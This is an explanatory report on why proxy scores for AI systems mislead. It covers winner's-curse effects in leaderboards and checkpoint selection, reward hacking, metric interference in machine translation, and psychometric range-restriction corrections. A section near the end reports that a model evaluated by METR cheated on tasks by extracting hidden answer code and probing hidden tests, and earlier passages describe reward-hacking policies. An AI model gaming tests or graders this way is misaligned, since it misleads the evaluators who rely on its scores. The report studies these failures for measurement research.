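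For anyone correlating Arena ratings with real outcomes, private testing adds an error that differs between models. If a developer submitted only one model, its rating has no winner's curse, but the rating of the best of 50 near-identical variants might be 14 points too high. An error of that size hardly matters when comparing models 100 points apart, but it is almost as large as the gap between two identical copies of Aya-Vision-8B, which had four other models ranked between them.

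### Choosing a checkpoint from one training run

The Arena operators had thousands of votes for each model, but a developer choosing among the checkpoints of a single run often has a few hundred test questions and much smaller real differences to detect. Chang, Zhang and Wu (2026), in *From Checkpoint Variation to Selection Gains in Supervised Fine-Tuning*, measured the gain from such a choice. They examined 1,038 checkpoints from 75 completed runs of supervised fine-tuning, which trains an existing model on example answers. The runs used models of up to 14 billion parameters, and most were on mathematics problems, with the rest on commonsense questions.

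In the median run, the best checkpoint scored 3.5 percentage points higher than the worst. Noise could produce much of this gap, so it may overstate the benefit of choosing carefully. One of the tests, GSM8K, has 1,319 grade-school mathematics problems. If 11 checkpoints each had a true accuracy of 70% on it and shared half of their noise variance, the best and worst scores would still differ by about 2.8 points on average.

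To measure the overstatement, Chang and colleagues split each run's test questions into two halves. They picked the checkpoint that scored highest on one half and compared it with the run's final checkpoint on both halves. They then swapped the halves and repeated the procedure for 200 different splits. The chosen checkpoint beat the final one by 1.33 points on the half used to select it, but by only 0.05 points on the other half, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.22 to 0.34. Nearly all of the apparent gain was specific to the questions used to select the checkpoint.

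Selecting without the correct answers reduced this effect but did not remove it, because the selection still used the questions. Chang and colleagues also tried picking the checkpoint that most often gave the most common answer among all checkpoints of the run. It scored 0.28 points higher than the final checkpoint on the half of the questions used for selection, and 0.03 points lower on the other half.

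The formula compares the winner with the average, but comparing it with the final checkpoint is a harder test. The final checkpoint has no winner's curse because nobody picked it for its score, and it may be better than average because it has had the most training. The 4% of the lead that remained on the second half is therefore not an estimate of the scores' reliability.

Chang and colleagues also analyzed 81 runs in which they selected checkpoints using validation questions separate from the test questions. The checkpoint with the best validation accuracy was 0.01 points worse than the final one, with an interval from −0.27 to 0.24. The checkpoint that agreed most with the others was 0.14 points better than the final one, with an interval from −0.05 to 0.32. They call these gains unresolved and warn against reading them as proof that selection is useless, since a true gain of 0.2 points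 would fit both intervals. In an overlapping set of 60 mathematics runs, selecting by validation accuracy helped on average in nine of the 19 training configurations and hurt in ten.

The choice of proxy mattered more. Many developers keep the checkpoint with the lowest validation loss, which measures how poorly a model predicts the example answers word by word. In the 75 runs, checkpoints chosen this way were on average 0.76 points less accurate than the final one, which a developer would get without selecting at all. Selecting by validation accuracy beat selecting by loss by 0.74 points in the set of 81. A developer who tried only these two rules would conclude that selecting by accuracy is worthwhile, when most of its advantage comes from how badly selecting by loss performs.

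Using more validation questions improved the choice of checkpoint. In the 60 mathematics runs, going from 32 questions to just over 300 raised the selected checkpoint's accuracy on untouched test questions by 0.32 points. The formula predicts an improvement, because with less noise, more of the winner's lead is real. Chang and colleagues then fixed their analysis in advance and trained 12 new models on commonsense tasks. Going from 32 to 1,024 questions raised accuracy by 0.87 points, but the selected checkpoints were still only 0.09 points better than the final ones, with an interval from −0.06 to 0.22.

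These results come from small fine-tuning runs and use test accuracy as a proxy for success in real use. Checkpoints of one run tend to be more alike than candidates from different runs. If the true spread in the example with 16 checkpoints were 3 points instead of 1, reliability would be 0.69, even with the full 2 points of noise. The winner would score 6.4 points above average, and 4.4 of those points would be real.

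## What changes when systems are trained against the proxy

So far, the developer has only chosen among existing checkpoints. Developers also train systems to raise the proxy score itself, for example by rewarding a chatbot for answers that a reward model scores highly. Choosing checkpoints by their proxy scores doesn't change the expected outcome at each score, because it doesn't change the checkpoints themselves. But training creates new systems that may reach a high score in a different way, so the same score can come with a worse outcome.

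### How training can move the line

In the running example, a checkpoint with a proxy score of *x* has an expected outcome of 0.70*x*, both in standard deviations above the average of the 200. Suppose the developer trains further checkpoints to raise the score, and they learn to write longer answers, which the reward model scores higher but which do nothing for users. If this adds *h* to the score, a trained checkpoint that scores *x* will do only as well in real use as an untrained one that scores *x* − *h*:

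$$E[y \mid x] = 0.70\,(x - h) = 0.70x - 0.70h$$

The line for trained checkpoints has the same slope but lies 0.70*h* lower. If *h* is the same for all of them, this shift doesn't affect their correlation. They scatter around the lower line as widely as before, so a developer who corrects their correlation for range restriction recovers the original 0.70. But every outcome the developer predicts from the old line is too high by 0.70*h*.

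More often, some systems will exploit the proxy more than others. Suppose that *h* has a standard deviation of 1 and is unrelated to anything else, and that without it the trained checkpoints' scores would also have a standard deviation of 1. Adding *h* doubles the variance of the proxy, so *u* is 1.41 and the correlation drops from 0.70 to 0.49. Direct selection that produced the same spread would have raised the correlation to 0.81. A developer who treats the extra spread as range enhancement and corrects for it gets 0.37, which is further from 0.70 than the trained checkpoints' actual correlation of 0.49. The correction fails because *u* measures only how widely scores spread, so even a precise estimate of it cannot correct for a change in what the scores measure.

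Training against a proxy doesn't always lower the real outcome expected at a given score. If practice on test-like problems teaches skills that users need, the score and the outcome both rise, and the trained systems may fall on or above the line that related scores to outcomes before the training.

### Reward hacking as a broken correlation

In one traffic simulator, where a few self-driving cars help regulate the flow of human drivers, a proxy failed completely. Average speed is a sensible proxy for shorter journey times because the two are correlated in ordinary driving. But when researchers trained the cars to maximize average speed, the cars blocked the on-ramps, which kept highway traffic moving freely while everyone waiting to join it stood still.

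*Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) defines *reward hacking* using cases like this. The base policy is the system's behaviour before optimization. A reward counts as a proxy if it correlates positively with the true reward across the situations and actions that the base policy produces, which excludes rewards that were never related to the goal. Reward hacking occurs when a policy optimized for the proxy earns less true reward than the base policy did. The correlation in this definition is across the actions of one system, whereas the correlations in earlier sections were across systems.

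The definition was tested in five environments. In the pandemic simulator, the proxy left out the political cost of some decisions, and in the glucose simulator, it put the price of insulin ahead of the patient's health. In another environment, a language model was optimized for a small reward model, with a larger one standing in for the true reward. In a toy world, a robot waters tomatoes but also earns proxy reward for standing in a sprinkler, where all the tomatoes appear to be watered. The table gives the median true reward over five training runs, and higher is better.

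| Environment | Base policy | Trained on the proxy | Trained on the proxy with the best penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.15 |
| Pandemic | −12.26 | −29.57 | −10.24 |
| Glucose (thousands) | −72.6 | −599.0 | −47.6 |
| Language model | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.94 |
| Tomato robot | 5.86 | 2.35 | 9.17 |

In every environment, the proxy correlated with the true reward under the base policy, and training on the proxy alone made the true reward much worse. The last column shows the effect of penalizing the policy for straying from the base policy. It somewhat overstates what a developer could achieve, because Laidlaw and colleagues report the best kind and strength of penalty as judged by the true reward, which a developer normally can't see. In the pandemic and glucose simulators, penalizing only unusual actions brought no improvement over the base policy, because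 small changes in each action can add up to very different situations. The penalties that worked there also covered the situations the policy reached.

Their main theorem gives a lower limit on the gain in true reward. Let *G* be the gain over the base policy in standard deviations, and *r* the correlation between proxy and true reward under the base policy. Then

$$G_{\text{true}} \ge \frac{1}{r}\left(G_{\text{proxy}} - \sqrt{(1-r^2)\,\chi^2}\right)$$

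The term χ² measures how far the new policy's behaviour has moved from the base policy's. It equals the ratio of how often the new policy takes an action to how often the base policy did, averaged over the new policy's actions, minus 1.

The theorem also shows how much safer selection is than training. Suppose a chatbot's answers have normally distributed scores that correlate at 0.70 with their true quality, and a filter discards the lower-scoring half. The chatbot then gives each remaining answer twice as often, so χ² is 1. The proxy gain is 0.80, and the theorem guarantees a true gain of only 0.12. The actual gain is 0.70 × 0.80, or 0.56, because filtering by score doesn't change the regression line of quality on score. If the filter keeps only the top tenth, χ² is 9 and the actual gain is 1.23, but the theorem allows a loss of 0.55. The guarantee is weak because it covers every change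 in behaviour with the same χ² and proxy gain, including changes that exploit the proxy's errors.

### Why a second model does not catch the problem

A developer who can't measure real outcomes might train a second reward model on separate data and use it to check the optimized system. This removes luck but not errors that both models share. The earlier example from *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions*, in which an accurate model's top choice achieves nothing, illustrates such an error. The example has one setting, *t*, which runs from 0 to 1. The true outcome rises steadily to a peak and then falls to zero at *t* = 1. The analyst fits a straight line through zero to unlimited noise-free data, spread evenly over all settings.

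If the outcome peaks at 10 when *t* = 0.99, the fitted line accounts for 96% of the variance in past outcomes. The line keeps rising until *t* = 1, so the analyst chooses that value, where the line predicts 9.95 but the true outcome is zero. Fitting either half of a split dataset would give the same line.

A more flexible model can fail in the same way. Such models need *regularization*, which constrains estimates that the data support only weakly. The paper proves that regularization can create a stable error in rarely observed situations, even if the model can represent the truth. A second model with the same regularization makes the same error.

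To see how large the effect could be in a realistic problem, the researchers simulated the assignment of refugees to 43 American locations. They set up the simulation so that no assignment could improve expected employment over random placement. The usual method predicts employment for each refugee in each location and adds up the predictions for the best assignment. It still produced estimated gains of around 60%, while published studies of real refugee data had reported gains of 22% to 75%. The real gains were not necessarily zero, and one of the teams behind those studies has since established gains with a method that doesn't depend on predicted outcomes. But accurate predictions of past outcomes were not enough to justify the original estimates. The method is also common. Of 55 articles in the journal *Management Science* that estimated a model and used it to improve decisions, 53 evaluated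 the improvement with a model of this kind.

### Checking whether trained systems fall below the line

A more reliable check needs real outcomes for some of the trained systems. The developer fits a line predicting outcome from proxy score, using only systems not trained against the proxy, and then compares each trained system's outcome with the line's prediction. If trained systems fall below the line on average, their scores overstate how well they will do.

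Suppose the developer has outcomes for 40 untrained checkpoints, and the fitted line is *y* = 0.70*x*. Ten trained checkpoints have an average score of 2.0, so the line predicts an average outcome of 1.40. Their actual average is 0.90, a shortfall of 0.50, which is more than a third of the predicted gain. These checkpoints still do much better than the average untrained one, so if the base policy was average, this would not be reward hacking by the definition in *Correlated Proxies*.

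The shortfall could still be chance. With *n* untrained and *m* trained systems, its standard error is

$$s\,\sqrt{\frac{1}{m}+\frac{1}{n}+\frac{d^2}{n\,s_x^2}}$$

Here *s* is the scatter around the line (0.71), *s*<sub>x</sub> is the standard deviation of the untrained systems' scores (1), and *d* is the distance between the two groups' average scores (2). The standard error is 0.34, and the 95% interval for the shift runs from about −1.2 to 0.2. With 100 untrained and 30 trained checkpoints, the interval would run from −0.9 to −0.1. Few developers have live results for 130 independent systems, so in practice the test will detect only large shifts.

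The last term under the root accounts for how far the trained systems lie from the centre of the data used to fit the line. If most of them score higher than any untrained system, the developer also has to assume that the line stays straight beyond those data. A relation that levels off at high scores would look just like a shift. Comparing the two groups only where their scores overlap is safer, but leaves fewer systems to compare.

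Noise in the proxy can also look like a shift. Suppose the proxy has a reliability of 0.8, and the developer trains 50 checkpoints that all have a true quality of 1.5. Noise alone will raise the highest of their scores to about 2.5, for which the line predicts an outcome of 1.75. That checkpoint's expected outcome is 1.31, because each unit of true quality raises the expected outcome by 0.70/0.8, or 0.875. The checkpoint falls 0.44 below the line, although training has not changed what the score measures.

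On a fresh test, which removes the luck, the checkpoint scores about 1.5 and the line predicts an outcome of 1.05, which is now 0.26 too low. Noise in the untrained systems' scores has flattened the line, so it underestimates outcomes for any group that is truly far better than average. A real shortfall of 0.26 would therefore go unnoticed. The developer needs both fresh scores for the trained systems and a slope adjusted for reliability. With the adjusted slope of 0.875, the prediction is the correct 1.31.

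*Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) applies a version of this test to two mathematics benchmarks. Models released after February 6, 2025 could have trained on the questions of AIME 2025, a competition for school students, while earlier models could not. The older benchmark, MATH-500, was available to all of them. The analysis uses 90 models in the range where the two groups' MATH-500 scores overlap. It predicts each model's AIME score from its MATH-500 score, with an added term for models released after that date. The suspect score here is AIME, so contamination would make later models score higher on it than earlier models with the same MATH-500 score.

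They were slightly above it, but the difference was not statistically significant (*p* = 0.15), and the paper does not rule out modest contamination. Even a clear shift would have been hard to interpret, because later models may differ from earlier ones in other ways, such as how much they were trained on competition problems.

### Translation metrics that help to produce the translations

The evidence of a shift is better in machine translation, where developers often use automatic metrics to both build and evaluate systems. Pombal, Guerreiro and colleagues (2025) call this *metric interference* in *Adding Chocolate to MINT* and study two forms of it.

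One way to train against a metric is to use it to select the training data. Researchers trained a small model, Gemma-2B, on 80,000 translations from a pool of 10 million, chosen either at random or for the highest scores on CometKiwi, MetricX-QE or xCOMET-QE. For English to Chinese, the best-scoring model on each of these metrics was the one trained on data selected with that metric. Filtering scored better than random sampling on most metrics, so the improvement was probably real, but the scores were little help in deciding which filter was best.

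The second form had stronger effects. A larger model, Tower-v2-7B, produced 20 candidate translations of each text, and a metric picked one. The team tried this with COMET and BLEURT, two neural metrics trained on human ratings. They also tried it with BLEU and with chrF, which is similar to BLEU but counts characters instead of words. The table shows the results for English to Chinese.

| Metric that picked the translation | COMET | BLEURT | chrF | BLEU |
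|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 87.22 | 72.89 | 43.23 | 44.46 |
| COMET | 88.38 | 72.55 | 39.75 | 40.21 |
| BLEURT | 87.06 | 74.33 | 38.91 | 39.14 |
| chrF | 87.15 | 72.78 | 43.45 | 43.97 |
| BLEU | 87.17 | 72.79 | 42.99 | 44.34 |

Picking translations by their COMET score raised COMET by more than a point and lowered the other three scores. Language models used as judges had the same problem. When Prometheus 2 picked Chinese-to-English translations, its own average score rose from 3.54 to 4.06, while COMET fell from 81.58 to 80.78.

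Picking one of 20 candidates is selection, and within the pool of candidates for a single text it leaves the expected quality at each score unchanged. It shifts the line when evaluators compare systems, because a model combined with a picking rule is a new system, and each of its translations scored highest on the metric among its candidates. These translations resemble the luckiest of the 50 checkpoints, except that their lead may come from a consistent bias in the metric, which a retest would not remove.

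Pombal and colleagues looked for the shift in individual translations. When they replaced the 7B model with a 70B model and used no metric to pick translations, COMET and chrF moved in the same direction for more than 70% of texts. When they kept the 7B model and used COMET to pick translations, the two metrics disagreed in COMET's favour for about a third of texts. Where chrF did not change, COMET rose by almost 2 points on average. Picking by BLEURT also raised COMET relative to chrF, though by less. A developer who tunes with one neural metric and evaluates with another therefore still gets inflated scores.

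The same shift appeared against human ratings. Using the 2024 WMT results for English to Chinese, the team compared GPT-4 and Tower-v2 with four systems that had not used COMET. Tower-v2 had used COMET to pick its translations. For a given difference in human ratings, the difference in COMET scores was more favourable to Tower-v2 than to GPT-4. That year's automatic ranking, which relied on MetricX and CometKiwi, placed Tower-v2 first in all 11 language pairs, but human raters did not, so leaving COMET out of the ranking had not been enough to remove the advantage. In *Preliminary Ranking of WMT25 General Machine Translation Systems*, the organizers warned that their 2025 automatic ranking might also favour systems that use metrics to pick among candidates, and that the human evaluation would replace it.

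Pombal and colleagues propose correcting the compromised metric's scores with MintAdjust, which estimates what they would have been without interference. They train a statistical model to predict COMET scores from several other metrics, using translations from systems that did not use COMET. They then replace the Tower-v2 system's actual COMET score with the model's prediction. This resembles the line-shift test but uses other metrics in place of real outcomes.

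The gains were small. The team measured how closely the confidence that one system was better than another, based on each metric's scores, matched the confidence based on human ratings, with 1 as a perfect match. Across all pairs that included Tower-v2, MintAdjust reached 0.8278 and uncorrected COMET 0.8277. Against three strong rivals, the figures were 0.685 and 0.678. Another version of MintAdjust reached 0.866 across all pairs, but it was the best of 18 versions tried on the same data, so its figure is probably too high. MintAdjust also has no access to human ratings, so if picking outputs by COMET inflates the other metrics too, the correction inherits part of the bias.

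### Giving every model the same preparation

MintAdjust and the line-shift test both need systems that nobody optimized for the metric. Such systems are hard to find for popular benchmarks, because developers train on very different and often secret data, some of which resembles the tests. In *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*, Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2026) instead train every model for the test.

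In one study, researchers fine-tuned 61 open models with up to 14 billion parameters on the training data for each of 24 benchmarks, producing 1,464 fine-tuned models. For each benchmark, every model was trained on the same examples and then tested. The researchers ranked the models on each benchmark and calculated Kendall's τ for all 276 pairs of benchmarks. With the original models, the mean τ was 0.52, so two benchmarks put about 76% of model pairs in the same order on average. After fine-tuning, the mean was 0.76, or about 88% of model pairs. Agreement rose for 274 of the 276 benchmark pairs. One of the largest gains was for NQ-Open, a question-answering test, whose average τ with the other benchmarks rose from 0.23 to 0.74.

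Unequal preparation would produce this pattern if it had shifted each model's scores by a different amount on each benchmark. Some of the disagreement between benchmarks therefore probably came from how developers had trained their models, not from real differences between abilities such as reasoning and knowledge. Fine-tuning may also have increased agreement in other ways, for example by teaching every model the expected answer format.

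The models also range in size from 70 million to 14 billion parameters, and such a wide range produces high correlations by itself. After equal preparation, a single factor accounted for 86% of the variance in scores, up from 70%, and models pretrained with more computing power scored higher on it. Much of the new agreement may therefore reflect large models outperforming small ones. For example, base models' perplexity before fine-tuning agreed with their benchmark results after fine-tuning at a mean τ of 0.78, but the relation was negative among the same-size variants that Zeng's team compared.

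None of the 24 benchmarks measures success in real use. Zhang and colleagues suggest that their rankings should carry over to practitioners' own tasks, but they tested only whether the benchmarks agree with one another, and benchmarks that agree can still all be poor predictors of what users need. Their method measures a model's potential after further training, so it could help a company choose which model to fine-tune for its own task. They recommend direct testing for anyone who wants to deploy a model without further training.

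### A time horizon that depends on how cheating counts

In June 2026, the evaluation organisation METR could not settle on a single *50% time horizon* for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol because the model had cheated on so many tasks. To calculate this score, METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains, METR estimates how long a human expert needs for each task, fits a curve for how the model's success rate changes with this time, and finds the task length at which the model succeeds half the time.

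METR (2026) defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies that the task forbids. In one task, GPT-5.6 Sol extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer. In another, it built exploits into its intermediate submissions to discover the contents of the hidden tests. METR detected cheating at a higher rate in GPT-5.6 Sol than in any other public model it had evaluated with the same basic software setup.

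METR normally counts cheating as failure, which gives a time horizon of 11.3 hours, with a 95% interval from 5 to 40 hours. If cheating counts as success, the estimate exceeds 270 hours. If METR discards the attempts that involved cheating, the estimate is 71 hours, with an interval from 13 to 11,400 hours. This interval is so wide because several of the longest and most informative tasks then have no data. METR considers none of these figures robust and regards all measurements above 16 hours as unreliable with its current tasks.

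Counting cheating as failure may underestimate the model, which might have solved some of those tasks honestly if it had found no shortcut. Counting it as success assumes that finding a flaw in the test is as useful as doing the work, and users would rarely agree. Discarding attempts that involved cheating selects tasks by how the model behaved on them, so the remaining tasks are no longer a fair sample.

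The interval from 5 to 40 hours covers only the statistical uncertainty under one of these treatments. The choice of treatment changes the estimate by a factor of more than 20, and collecting more attempts of the same kind would not reduce that difference. METR adds that the prompts and the wording of the instructions can affect how often a model cheats.

There is no sign that OpenAI trained GPT-5.6 Sol on METR's tasks, but a model trained on automatically graded problems can learn to exploit graders in general, which has the same effect on the score. A relation between time horizons and real use found in models that rarely cheated may therefore not hold for this one. METR instead used the long-term trend and benchmark results supplied by OpenAI to judge that the model was not far beyond the state of the art in software and research tasks. Those benchmarks are also proxies, and some may have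 the same weakness.

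## Psychometric corrections for range restriction

If training hasn't changed what a proxy measures, a developer can try to correct for the effect of selection with a formula. Psychologists do this for hiring and admissions tests, using the correlation between test scores and later performance among the people selected to estimate the correlation among all applicants. Researchers who skip this step may judge how well an exam selects applicants by how well it ranks those who passed. *Correcting the predictive validity of a selection test* reports that the British psychologist Cyril Burt called this a "time-honoured fallacy".

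The right correction formula depends on whether the selection was based on the proxy score, another recorded quantity, several recorded quantities, or a judgement that nobody wrote down. The names Case II and Case III come from a 1949 book by the psychologist Robert Thorndike.

### Case II: selection on the proxy score

Case II applies when the developer kept systems by their proxy scores alone. It solves the shrinkage formula for the true correlation:

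$$\hat\rho = \frac{r/u}{\sqrt{1 - r^2 + r^2/u^2}}$$

In the running example, *r* is 0.37 among the 20 finalists and *u* is 0.41. The numerator is 0.90 and the denominator is 1.30, so the estimate is 0.70, which equals the true correlation across all 200 checkpoints.

A correlation from 20 finalists is imprecise, though, and the correction magnifies the error. The 95% interval around 0.37 runs from −0.09 to 0.70. Correcting both ends gives −0.21 to 0.92, which hardly narrows down the true correlation. With an observed correlation of 0.37, the developer would need about 165 finalists, all from the top tenth, for the corrected interval to exclude true correlations below 0.50.

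This formula leaves a correlation of zero unchanged, so a correlation that isn't statistically significant before the correction isn't significant afterwards either. *Admission testing for higher education*, which corrects for students who chose not to enrol or who dropped out, therefore reports significance tests on the uncorrected correlations.

Case II also assumes that the proxy and the outcome have a linear relationship in the candidate population, with equal scatter around the line. According to *A Missing Data Approach to Correct for Direct and Indirect Range Restrictions*, corrected correlations are less biased than uncorrected ones even under many violations of these assumptions. The correction is most accurate when selection keeps a large share of candidates and the proxy is strong. It is harder to trust when a developer keeps only the top tenth, because the finalists provide no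 information about the relationship below the cutoff. In the earlier example where outcomes improve up to the cutoff and worsen beyond it, the correlation is −0.37 among the finalists and 0.60 across all checkpoints, but Case II would return −0.70.

To use Case II, a developer has to save the proxy scores of all candidates, including the discarded ones, from the version of the test used for selection. This takes little effort. Case II also assumes that selection depended only on the score, which is the assumption most likely to fail.

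### Case III: selection on another recorded quantity

Suppose instead that the developer selected on a recorded quantity *z*, such as an average staff rating. Case III uses three correlations from the selected set and the ratio *u*<sub>z</sub>, which is *u* calculated for *z*. With *q* = 1/*u*<sub>z</sub>² − 1,

$$\hat\rho_{xy} = \frac{r_{xy} + q\,r_{xz}\,r_{yz}}{\sqrt{(1+q\,r_{xz}^2)(1+q\,r_{yz}^2)}}$$

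This restores the part of the relation between proxy and outcome that selection on *z* removed. In an earlier example, the developer added a staff rating to the proxy score and kept the top 10% by the total, which is *z* here. That selection reduced the correlation between proxy and outcome from 0.70 to 0.20. Among the finalists, the total correlates at 0.61 with the proxy and at 0.55 with the outcome. With *u*<sub>z</sub> at 0.41, *q* is 4.9, and the formula gives 1.86/2.66, or 0.70.

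Case II would give only 0.33 for the same finalists. It does even worse when the proxy's true correlation is 0.30. The correlation among the finalists is then −0.29, and because Case II never changes the sign of a correlation, it moves the estimate further from the truth, to −0.40.

The error is smaller when the developer selects on a variable only moderately related to both measures. If proxy, outcome and *z* all correlate at 0.50 with one another and the developer keeps the top half by *z*, the correlation between proxy and outcome falls to 0.41. Case II corrects this to about 0.44. In 2007, Sackett and colleagues simulated two measures with a true correlation of 0.50 and a third that correlated at 0.50 with each of them. They tried several selection rules, each of which kept half of the cases, and then applied Case II to each result.

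| What decided the selection | Observed correlation | Case II estimate |
|---|---|---|
| First measure alone | 0.33 | 0.50 |
| Third measure alone | 0.42 | 0.46 |
| First measure, then second, as separate hurdles | 0.35 | 0.48 |
| Sum of first and third measures | 0.28 | 0.37 |
| Sum of first and second measures | 0.05 | 0.07 |

Case II loses little accuracy here when selection applies a separate cutoff to each measure, but it is almost useless when selection is based on their sum. The correct formula brings the 0.05 in the last row back to 0.50. A release decision resembles the situation in that row when it is based on the sum of the proxy score and the score from a staff trial that predicts the outcome well.

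A developer who reruns the benchmark may also choose the wrong formula. When the proxy has a reliability of 0.8, the finalists' fresh scores correlate with their outcomes at 0.45. Because the developer selected on the original scores, the correct formula is Case III, with the original score as *z*. It gives a corrected correlation of 0.70, while applying Case II to the fresh scores gives 0.59.

Case III requires the value of *z* for every candidate. Hunter, Schmidt and Le (2006) point out in *Implications of Direct and Indirect Range Restriction for Meta-Analysis Methods and Findings* that employers seldom have enough information about *z* to use the formula. Developers can record *z*, but they may not have selected on the recorded value alone. If a team ranks checkpoints by their total and then makes exceptions for two that people liked, it has selected partly on something that isn't in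 the log.

The corrected estimate is also imprecise, because all three correlations come from the same few finalists. With 20 finalists, the correlation of 0.55 between the total and the outcome has a 95% confidence interval from 0.14 to 0.80. Raising that correlation from the bottom of its interval to the top, with the other two held fixed, raises the corrected estimate from 0.35 to 0.76. Allen and Dunbar, in *Standard Errors of Correlations Adjusted for Incidental Selection*, give approximations for the uncertainty of this correction, but they are for large samples.

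### Pearson–Lawley: selection on several recorded quantities

In 1943 the statistician D. N. Lawley generalized Pearson's correction to any number of selection variables. His version requires a developer to know which quantities influenced the selection decision, but not how much weight each one had.

It is easiest to understand as a regression. The developer uses the finalists to estimate how the outcome depends on all the selection variables together, then applies those slopes to the full candidate population. Let *S* be the table of variances and covariances of the selection variables among the finalists, *s* the list of their covariances with the outcome, and Σ the same table as *S* for all candidates. The slopes *b* and the estimated covariances with the outcome across all candidates are

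$$b = S^{-1}s, \qquad \hat\sigma = \Sigma\, b$$

The estimated variance of the outcome is the residual variance among the finalists plus *b*ᵀΣ*b*, the variance that the selection variables explain across all candidates. Dividing each covariance by the standard deviations of its two variables gives their correlation.

In the staff-rating example, regressing the outcome on the proxy and the rating among the finalists gives slopes of 0.37 for the proxy and 0.59 for the rating. The proxy and the rating correlate at 0.56 across all 200 checkpoints, so a checkpoint one standard deviation higher on the proxy is on average 0.56 standard deviations higher on the rating. Its expected outcome is therefore 0.37 + 0.59 × 0.56, or 0.70, higher. Because the outcome has a variance of 1 across all checkpoints, the correlation between the proxy and the outcome is also 0.70.

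Sackett and colleagues applied the multivariate correction to 1,787 students who had passed the entrance exam for medical and dental school in Belgium, which about 30% of candidates pass. Among these students, scores on the exam's science and cognitive ability tests correlated at 0.13. Both tests counted toward the total score that decided admission. The correction raised the correlation to 0.46, whereas Case II would have raised it to 0.16.

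*Predictive validity of admission tests and educational attainment on preclinical academic performance* applies the same correction to medical students admitted on both school grades and test scores. It takes the unrestricted variances and covariances from all applicants. Hunter's team says such information is rare outside military testing, where one organization tests everyone and keeps the results. An AI developer is in much the same position as the military, since it can run every benchmark on every checkpoint.

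Developers usually don't have scores from every stage for all candidates. In the Copilot project, for example, scores from the later stages exist only for candidates that survived the earlier ones. Developers can then apply the correction backwards, one stage at a time, if they logged what each selection was based on, but errors build up with each stage. The assumption most likely to fail is that the logs contain every influence on each decision that also helps to predict the outcome. For example, a colleague's warning about a checkpoint may never be logged.

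### Correcting for noise in the right order

The standard correction for noise divides the observed correlation by the square root of the reliability of each noisy measure. A developer choosing between models should usually correct only for noise in the outcome, because the choice will rest on noisy proxy scores. The useful figure is how well those scores predict true success, which psychologists call *operational validity*.

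Reliability itself changes with selection, because real differences shrink while the noise stays the same. When noise has the same variance in both groups, reliability across all candidates is

$$R = 1 - u^2(1 - R_s)$$

where *R*<sub>s</sub> is the reliability in the selected set and *u* is the ratio of the measure's own standard deviations. *Meta-Analysis of Interrater Reliability of Supervisory Performance Ratings* uses this formula to correct the reliability of job performance ratings.

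Suppose that live trials in the running example have a reliability of 0.80 across all 200 checkpoints. The outcome varies less among the 20 finalists, so its reliability among them is only 0.66. The developer should first divide 0.37 by √0.66, which gives 0.46, and then apply Case II, which gives 0.78. This is correct because dividing the correlation across all 200 checkpoints, 0.70, by √0.80 also gives 0.78. Applying Case II first and then dividing by √0.66 gives 0.86, which is too high because the finalists' reliability doesn't apply to all 200 checkpoints.

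To estimate how true quality relates to the outcome, Hunter and colleagues recommend correcting for noise in the proxy last, after correcting for range restriction, and using the proxy's reliability across all candidates. Selecting directly on proxy scores makes true quality and noise negatively correlated among the selected candidates, so the usual definition of reliability, which assumes they are uncorrelated, no longer applies to those candidates' scores.

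### Case IV: selection on something nobody recorded

Most hiring decisions rest partly on an impression that nobody recorded as a score. Hunter and colleagues developed Case IV for this situation. They assume that the employer ranked applicants by some unrecorded "suitability" without using the test under study. Suitability is then related to applicants' true ability but not to the random error in their test scores. Selection therefore narrows the spread of true ability but not the spread of the error, so *u* for the observed test scores understates the range restriction in true ability.

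Their main example is a collection of 425 studies by the US Employment Service, which compared people's scores on an aptitude test with their supervisors' ratings. The average correlation was 0.26, and *u* for the test scores was 0.67. Case IV corrects this in five steps:

1. Divide by the square root of the ratings' reliability among employees, which was 0.47. This gives 0.38.
2. Convert the test's reliability of 0.81 among applicants to its value among employees, 1 − 0.19/0.67², or 0.58. Dividing 0.38 by the square root of 0.58 gives 0.50.
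3. Calculate *u* for true ability, √((0.67² − 0.19)/0.81), or 0.57.
4. Apply the Case II formula with this smaller *u*, which gives 0.71.
5. Multiply by √0.81 to put the noise in the test back. The result, 0.64, is the operational validity.

Hunter and colleagues report 0.66, slightly higher than the value calculated from their printed inputs. An earlier analysis that treated the selection as direct gave 0.54. For jobs of medium complexity, which make up more than half of the US workforce, the estimate rose from 0.49 to 0.66. Hunter and colleagues concluded that previous meta-analyses, which pool the results of many studies, had underestimated the correlation between mental ability and job performance by about 25%.

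Case IV assumes that suitability, the selection variable, is related to the outcome only through what the proxy measures. *Revisiting Case IV* (2013) calls this assumption untestable, because suitability is unobserved, and argues that it may be difficult to meet.

Staff trials are likely to violate it, because developers run them to learn what they can't learn from the benchmark. Suppose a developer keeps the top 10% by staff rating alone and then loses the ratings. As in the earlier example, the ratings have a correlation of 0.80 with the outcome. The proxy has a reliability of 0.8, and the outcome is free of noise.

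| True correlation | Among finalists | Case II | Case IV |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 0.56 | 0.62 | 0.65 |
| 0.30 | 0.21 | 0.22 | 0.22 |

Case IV corrects too little in both rows. The weak proxy in the second row is only loosely related to the staff rating, so its scores are spread almost as widely among the finalists as among all candidates. Both formulas therefore barely change the correlation, even though selection has greatly narrowed the range of outcomes.

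Hunter's team acknowledges that Case IV generally undercorrects when its assumption fails. Le and Schmidt (2006), in *Correcting for Indirect Range Restriction in Meta-Analysis*, found in simulations that it was still more accurate than Case II. But both had helped develop the method, and *Revisiting Case IV* argues that earlier simulations did not reveal the full extent of its bias. In the table, Case IV is at least as accurate as Case II, but its estimate of 0.22 is still well below the true value of 0.30.

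A later method, Case V, also uses the narrowing of the outcome's range. *Correction for Range Restriction in Meta‐Analysis Revisited* reports that Case V estimated average correlations very accurately in simulations. The method needs the spread of outcomes across the whole population, which a developer doesn't have if they never tested the discarded checkpoints.

For Case IV, a developer has to log every candidate's proxy score and know the proxy's reliability across candidates and the outcome's reliability among finalists. The people who made the decision must not have seen the proxy scores, or the noise in those scores would have influenced the selection. A developer can sometimes detect this from the data, because *u* can't fall below √(1 − *R*) in a large set if selection ignores the noise. With a reliability of 0.8, that minimum is 0.45, so the value of 0.41 in the running example would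 be a sign that the scores had influenced the decision.

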